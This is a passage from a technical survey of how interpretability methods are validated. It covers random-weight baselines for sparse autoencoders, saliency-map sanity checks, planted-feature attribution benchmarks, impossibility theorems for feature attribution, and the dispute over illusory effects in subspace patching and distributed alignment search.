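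That claim is too strong, because no single baseline does so on every score. The nearly frozen decoder is also not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a feature perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers that maximum from 0.6 to 0.31, but the SAE still scored 0.637 on probing and 0.681 on editing, so the scores do depend only weakly on learning the right directions.

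The causal editing score is also flawed because it averages success at changing the target attribute with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The random decoder's 0.554 on Gemma is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing, while the trained SAE's 0.720 is a real advantage. Across all layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

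Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Their control is also useful for checking individual findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the effects of supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). The effect was 15.9 standard deviations beyond ordinary variation between training runs. It was 16.4 when 32,768 random directions replaced the SAE's encoder, so the paper doesn't treat the detection as evidence about SAE features.

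### Interpretable features in random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, SAEs from the trained and random models had similar automated interpretation scores, especially for the larger models. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

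A likely reason is that the text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. If activations have the form $x = Dz$ with a sparse $z$, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse features in new directions. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, but they don't determine whether this or the preserved structure explains the result.

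Latents from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those from the random models mostly still responded to only one or a few. A reply in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the result, points out that "activates on this token" is the easiest description for a language model to write and test. The reply also quotes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Many features responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't sensibly interpret the others.

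This reply explains the high scores but doesn't defend them as evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues agree that trained models have more abstract features. *SAEBench* includes a similar comparison on Pythia-1B. SAEs for the random model did about as well as probes on its raw activations, or worse, so they added no useful abstraction. SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher than those for the random model on automated interpretation, and lower on TPP.

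## Input attribution tested on data with planted decisive features

Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random transformers had a forerunner in image recognition. When attribution methods score the pixels of an image, the scores form a *saliency map*, in which high-scoring pixels appear bright. Besides gradients and integrated gradients, researchers often use these methods:

- *SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.
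- *Guided backpropagation* computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back.
- *Grad-CAM* uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map.
- *LIME* alters parts of the input at random and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.
- *SHAP* estimates each feature's Shapley value.
- *LRP* (layer-wise relevance propagation) starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each unit, layer by layer.

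In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output layer down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even after all the learned weights were gone, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost at once. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image can remain visible in the map even when the gradients are noise.

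*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in response that the outcome depends on the images. It used composite images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps for a random network looked different. In an ordinary photograph, the relevant pixels are often the edges of the main object, so even an edge detector can seem to explain the prediction.

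### Forcing a network to use a planted feature

A randomisation test shows whether an attribution map depends on the network, but not whether the map is correct. To test correctness, researchers plant a feature in the data that predicts the label, confirm that the trained network relies on it, and measure how much of the attribution falls on it.

A network may not rely on a planted feature even when that feature always matches the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined a benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Its designers had assumed that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these images was highly accurate when given either the background or the animal alone, so nobody knew which one it used. They raise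 a similar objection to Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which expects high scores for an object that matches the label even when the network could rely entirely on the background.

Their solution is to make the original image useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced each label with the result of a coin flip. They then altered only the images whose new label was positive, by blurring them, changing the brightness, shifting the hue, or adding pixel noise or a watermark. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%. More generally, if the experimenter keeps each label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise, such a network's expected accuracy is at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. A much higher score on a large test set therefore shows that the network uses the alteration.

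Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered region. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, although the network based its "negative" answers on the absence. SHAP also did worse on less visible watermarks, which are the ones people most need help with.

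Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text, using a network's attention weights as the scores. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, the network had to use the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% on average over 11 training runs. This is probably because an earlier layer had already mixed information from neighbouring words into each vector, so the network could get information about an article by attending to the word beside it.

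Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before using an attribution method in practice. Developers would train a network that must use a known feature, then check that the method highlights it.

### Cues that the user does not expect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attribution maps would alert someone who doesn't know about the planted cue. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% moved to the cue's class. In a normal network, fewer than 10% moved.

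The table gives results for the tag on hand X-rays. The scores measure visual similarity, where 1 means identical images and values from 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderate similarity. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, tag present, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
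| Normal network, tag present, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant with normal network, no tag present | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but only somewhat less when the network ignored it. For dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map was closer to the ideal (0.76) than the reliant network's (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

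The last row represents a user who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. Three of the four scores are low, so the maps of the two networks differed, but a user normally has no sound network for comparison. The maps of two sound networks might also differ as much.

In the same study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who saw only predictions gave the reliant network a median of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. Those who used TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive the output is to a concept the user specifies, gave it 3 without a warning and 2 with one. Explanations therefore made people somewhat more doubtful, but people rejected the network only when they had both TCAV and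 a warning.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown cues, and argues that some may be effective. But an attribution map of one test image can't show a cue that the image lacks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in the data for a task of telling sheep from cows. The network learned to treat the patch as the sign of a sheep, so it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason, because the missing patch was visible only in the training images.

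### Suppressors and bright watermarks

Stefan Haufe's research group counts a method as wrong when it highlights a suppressor variable, because the variable has no statistical association with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* applied this standard to linear classifiers of synthetic images. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the test to nonlinear tasks, with Tetris-like shapes on three kinds of background, and added baselines that do not use the network.

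Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a remedy called PatternLocal. It approximates the network near one input with a linear model, then converts that model's weights into a pattern, much as Haufe and colleagues had done for brain decoders. On *XAI-TRIS*, it consistently highlighted fewer irrelevant pixels than other methods. They first tuned it extensively on that benchmark, and such tuning may not be possible where nobody knows the right answer.

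The group's newest test suggests that suppressors are not the main problem. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. The table shows how well each network separated the animals (AUROC, where 50% is guessing):

| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: on half of each | Test: none |
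|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| On half of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The first network clearly used the watermark as a sign of a dog and the second did not, but their maps hardly differed. With all five attribution methods, pixels in the watermarked area scored about twice the image average when the watermark was present and about the average when it wasn't. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this ratio. When Clark and colleagues compared the first two settings, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 or 3%. For a simple edge detector, the watermark's presence explained 39%.

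Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, and retrained the networks. The pictures did not change, but several methods now gave the watermarked area a lower share of the attribution than before the watermark was added. The formula for integrated gradients helps explain this. With the usual baseline of zero, a pixel whose value is near zero gets a score near zero, however much the network depends on it, and reversing the encoding moves bright pixels towards zero.

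These results are strong evidence against using such maps to find shortcuts, though they don't show that every highlighted watermark was an error. The third network was trained without watermarks and did worse when one appeared, so the watermark affected its output. Clark and colleagues also took the absolute value of every score, which discards the sign. In the 2018 tests, the sign was the part of integrated gradients that changed most in response to random weights.

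### Measuring importance in the network itself

Other recent benchmarks are designed to derive the correct attribution from the network instead of the data. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each synthetic dataset with a handcrafted network, because networks trained on the same data can be equally accurate while using different features. *AttributionLab* (2023) also used a fully synthetic setting. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) instead trains networks on geometric shapes placed over crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. The scenes don't predict the label, so it is reasonable to assume, though not certain, that the network uses the shapes.

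Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure importance by intervention. They remove one part of the input, such as a bird's wings, and record how much the network's output changes. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removal doesn't create an unfamiliar input. They compared nine methods across bird silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. Similarity is 1 when the scores match the measured importance exactly, and AUC is 0.5 for a random map:

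| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.560 |

No method did well on every test. LIME and KernelSHAP had high AUC on silhouettes because they first divide the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background. But their low similarity shows that they didn't identify the important parts of the bird. On time series, the best similarity was 0.522, from a method that hides random stretches of the input.

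The gradient's near-perfect result on tables follows almost directly from how the researchers defined importance. Each feature took values in steps of 0.01, and its importance was the change in output when it fell by one step, which is approximately the gradient times 0.01. Integrated gradients measure the change along the whole path from zero, so a low score on this test doesn't mean that they measure that change badly. Removing one part at a time also misses redundant parts, as single ablations do.

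### Why some methods can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this mismatch between question and method can make attributions useless for some purposes. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. One is completeness, which here compares the output on the input $x$ with the average output on the baseline:

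$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X),$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the baseline distribution. The other is *linearity*, which means that whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes slightly, for example whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of getting a loan. The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously around its current value, with part of the baseline outside the range the user is asking about. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine the behaviour in that range with various piecewise linear shapes outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second requirement.

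Now take any rule for deciding between two behaviours from the attributions. Let its specificity be its lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the same for the second. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip gives 0.5 for each and already reaches this limit.

A single feature is enough to see why. Let its current value be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness then fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the function does near 1:

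| Function | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ | 1 | −1 |
| $\min(1, 2x)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - 2x$ | 0 | −2 |

The first three functions have the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises the output of the first, lowers that of the second and leaves the third unchanged. The fourth is the most sensitive but gets a score of zero. The argument extends by linearity to models with many features, because each feature in a sum of separate functions gets its own function's score.

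This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might not have the troublesome shapes. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing when used to predict whether the output would rise and whether it was sensitive to the feature. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a feature, whereas users of these methods normally look at whole regions.

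The theorem doesn't rule out using attribution for other questions or with other baselines. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, correctly shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. SHAP and integrated gradients still divide up the difference in output from the baseline as defined. If the baseline differs from the input only in the feature of interest, and by exactly the change in question, integrated gradients correctly assign that feature the whole change in output. But running the network on the two inputs gives the same number without any attribution method.

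*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on rankings of features across retrained models. When two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each model then can't stay the same from one model to the next, unless it leaves those two features unranked. The proof has been checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

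Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the network directly on many altered inputs. Suppose the output changes no faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by at least 0.01. By their formula, $n$ random tests detect such an effect with probability at least $1 - 0.6^n$, which is about 92% for five tests. For ten pixels varied together, detecting an effect with 90% probability takes about 20,000 tests. Testing this way is practical for a suspected watermark but not for searching every group of pixels in an image.

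## Mathematical counterexamples to evidence from interventions

Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to test a network directly works well for inputs, because the network could still receive an altered image. But when researchers overwrite part of an activation inside the network, they can create a combination of values that no input produces, and later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to their normal operation. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the part to overwrite.

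### Patching along a direction

Patching a whole component replaces everything it carries. Networks often spread one variable over many neurons and use one neuron for several variables, so researchers may want to replace a single variable and leave the rest alone. In *subspace patching*, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along one or a few chosen directions. For a direction $v$ of length 1, a base activation $h_b$ and a source activation $h_s$, the patched activation is

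$$h' = h_b + \big(v^{\mathsf T}(h_s - h_b)\big)\,v .$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ keeps its base value.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can matter with a variant of the tiny AND network in which each hidden unit mixes both inputs. The inputs $p$ and $q$ are 0 or 1, the hidden units are $h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q$ and $h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$, and the network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. If $h_1$ represented $p$, copying its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the output to "true", but the sum reaches only 1.54. The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees, so the direction that carries $p$ is $(0.94, 0.34)$. Patching along that direction raises the sum to 1.88 and gives the right output.

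*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. It rotates the activation with an adjustable matrix, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between base and source, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. With the network's weights fixed, training adjusts the rotation until the output matches the high-level model's output after the same swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method so that training also determines how many directions to swap.

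Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a small network that computes whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, and reached an IIA of 100% for a model with the two inner equalities as variables. They also reached 100% on a language task, for a model whose variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that the subspace DAS found for this variable held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them, so even a perfect IIA was not enough to determine what the subspace represented.

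### A direction that creates its own effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a counterexample that takes only a few lines of arithmetic. A network with one input $x$ has three hidden units and the output

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The output always equals $x$, and the signal travels only through $h_3$. Unit $h_1$ copies the input but has no effect on the output. Unit $h_2$ would affect the output if it were active, but no input activates it.

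We now patch from a run on $x' = 5$ into a run on $x = 1$ along the equal mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$. The activations differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, so the difference along $v$ is $4/\sqrt 2$, and the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the base activation. This sets $h_2$ to 2, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had replaced the input $x$ with $x'$.

| What the patch replaces | $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ | Output |
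|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Difference of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching both units completely shows that they don't carry the input to the output, but a researcher who tried only the equal mix would conclude that it does. Patching the mix changes the output because $h_1$ differs between the two inputs, the patch turns that difference into a change in $h_2$, and $h_2$ can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ *causally disconnected* and $h_2$ *dormant*. For a mix at angle $\alpha$ to $h_1$, the patch changes $h_2$ by $(x' - x)\sin\alpha\cos\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect among these mixes would choose the equal one.

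A transformer's MLPs can contain many such pairs. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on anything later.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in indirect object identification. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to pick the name that isn't repeated. The layer-8 MLP lies between these two groups, but earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They measured the percentage fall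 in the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name now has the higher logit on average.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
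| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching the entire MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. Most of the direction's effect depended on the part of it that nothing reads. Removing the disconnected part of the residual direction reduced that direction's effect only a little, but here the researchers defined "disconnected" using only the three main heads that read the signal.

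The MLP direction might instead reflect two real signals that normally cancel out, like the mix and the difference in the small network. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely. Their best evidence comes from training DAS on an MLP with random weights that received the same input as the real one. They added to the real MLP's output only the change that the patch caused. The direction they found lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction did. A random MLP still passes on information from the residual stream and can still write in any direction, so the effect depends more on where the layer is than on what it has learned.

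They found the same pattern for facts. In a larger GPT-2, patching along one learned direction in an MLP could change the city in which the model placed a landmark, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. They also studied ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, intervening along a single direction had nearly the same effect as the ROME edit, and this intervention also failed without the disconnected part of its direction. This could explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

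### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that the small network can equally well be described as computing $x - x + x$, where the equal mix carries $+x$, the difference carries $-x$, and $h_3$ carries $+x$. Both descriptions give the same output for every input. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network but argue that real networks are different, because attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units and the alternative description would have to mix activations across them.

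Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of removing the disconnected part would reject $h_3$, the direction everyone accepts. The part of $h_3$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one has length 0.45. Rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues do, removes the shortfall, because the patched activation becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues incorrectly say in a footnote that rescaling would make the shortfall worse. The misleading mix also passes after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction, and both candidates lie along it once the disconnected part is removed. The test therefore can't distinguish them in this network. It can give different results in GPT-2, where the part of the MLP that can affect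 the output has 768 dimensions.

Their more general objection is sound. Inputs change activations along directions that nothing later in the network uses, so a correct direction can also have a disconnected part. The size of that part alone does not show that a direction is misleading.

The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues argue that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, given that the model gets 91.6% of the examples right. They note that the logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so three with this effect would be enough to change the answer. In the experiments on facts, Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single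 pair of facts, so it may only have learned to return one answer.

Wu and colleagues found the name signal in the same place as Makelov and colleagues did, with DAS reaching an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The two groups still disagree about how to describe an effect that appears only under intervention. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported case as a discovery about hidden causal structure, which is reasonable if the question is what someone could make the network do. But the random-weight test strongly favours Makelov and colleagues on how GPT-2 normally completes the sentence.

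### Activations outside their normal range

Every natural activation in the small network has the form $(x, 0, x)$, so even the correct patch of $h_3$ creates an activation, $(1, 0, 5)$, that no input produces. The mismatch between $h_1$ and $h_3$ is harmless because no later part of the network uses $h_1$.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that such departures from the natural range are almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it lies $r\sqrt 2$ from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also measured these departures in language models when they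 patched with average differences between classes, with sparse autoencoder reconstructions and with DAS.

They call a departure *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. Their example has four inputs to a layer of three ReLU units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

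A positive sum means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to each class B activation.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
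| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the first does so through $u_3$, which no natural activation switches on. The first patch can also have harmful effects that appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a signal of strength 0.8 from elsewhere has no effect on natural activations, but after the first patch it makes the network answer C, a third class.

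Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation back to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A activations. In the example this removes the effect, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. The nearest such point is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of class A. Its sum is 0, so the network would not assign it to class A, even though it is the average of two natural class-A activations.

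Their other remedy adds a term to DAS training that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the same variable values. With a small weight, this term reduced the departure from natural activations in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering IIA. In 30 runs on artificial data, directions with smaller departures also transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller departure can still open a hidden pathway, and that they have no general way to recognise harmful departures.

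Some researchers avoid the problem by changing how they choose or apply the intervention. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that carry as little information about each other as possible, instead of those with the largest patching effect. That would rule out splitting $h_1$ and $h_2$ into their mix and their difference, since the mix and the difference both equal $x/\sqrt 2$ on every natural input. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface where natural activations lie, instead of in a straight line.

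Other researchers check the activations after intervening. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its patched activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within 10% of theirs. Patching one token position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position disturbed the activations about as much but had no such effect. This is good evidence against general disruption, but a small change along a dormant direction could pass the same checks. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) can be used to measure how well such checks work. It takes a real model and adds pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's prompts, so the researchers know which interventions are pernicious and can score detectors on whether they identify them.

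### When a part has more effect than the whole

In GPT-2, the learned residual direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from patching the whole residual stream that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and $w$ the gradient of the output measure. To first order, patching along a unit direction $d$ has the effect

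$$e(d) = (w^{\mathsf T} d)(d^{\mathsf T}\Delta).$$

Adding this up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives $w^{\mathsf T}\Delta$, the effect of patching everything. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the other parts together change the output in the opposite direction. The small network is linear, so the rule holds exactly. The mix contributes +4, the difference −4 and $h_3$ +4, for a total change of 4.

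A larger effect doesn't mean that a direction isolates the variable better. Suppose an input changes the activation by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the gradient is $w = (1, 1)$. The direction of the actual change has an effect of 1, the same as the whole. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the activation along the second coordinate, which the input never changes. The perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. If the angle between $\Delta$ and $w$ is $\theta$, the largest possible ratio of part to whole is

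$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

In the network of Makelov and colleagues, $\theta$ is about 72 degrees and the ratio is about 2.1. A direction trained for the largest effect would raise the output from 1 to about 9.3, although changing the input itself raises it only to 5.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer and so favours directions with a larger effect than changing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the final activation before the output, where replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, they found a direction with a significantly larger effect than this full replacement. DAS with cross-entropy also exceeded the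 effect of full replacement in 1,096 of these combinations. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of changing the input, depending on the model. When they started from the same directions but trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, the median result differed from that effect by only 3.0%.

They then mapped six small models by patching one part of the sentence at one layer at a time. DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect where whole-activation patching had no significant positive effect, but most of these DAS effects were small. Much of the extra effect came through attention. In one movie-review example, patching the whole activation at a verb produced 9% of the effect of changing the input, while patching the DAS direction produced 86%. When they held later attention weights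 at their original values, DAS also produced only 9%.

On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, DAS had a median score two to three times that of whole-activation patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to the training objective, not to better localisation. The difference may not show up in IIA, which cannot exceed 100%. In 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS exceeded the effect of changing the input, both methods got every test pair right.

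### Comparing a learned direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned direction:

1. Patch the whole activation at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence at that layer, and use whichever shows the larger contribution.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this contribution, and don't count any excess as stronger evidence.
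3. If the whole activation has no significant positive effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen.

The check would flag the MLP direction in GPT-2, since patching the whole MLP had no positive effect. But it would also give a ratio of about 1.14 for the residual direction, which Makelov and colleagues had good evidence for. That direction still had an effect after its disconnected part was removed, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the reading heads were most sensitive to. An excess is therefore a reason to discount the size of an effect, but not to reject the direction.

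Patching two places at once helps with redundancy, and would reveal both working units of the three-unit OR network. With three copies of $a$, patching any two would still not reveal the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their reference misses signals that depend on three or more parts of the sentence.

The check's result also depends on what counts as the whole. If the whole is $h_1$ and $h_2$, the misleading mix has an effect of 4 while the whole has an effect of 0, so the check flags the mix. If the whole is the entire hidden layer, both have an effect of 4, and the check does not flag the mix.

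## Complete enumeration in tiny networks and tests on untrained ones

Even when every intervention keeps a network within its normal range, incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of a behaviour identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. Researchers have tested for this by listing every candidate explanation of a very small network. They have also run standard methods on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing for a method to find.

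### Every explanation of a network that computes XOR

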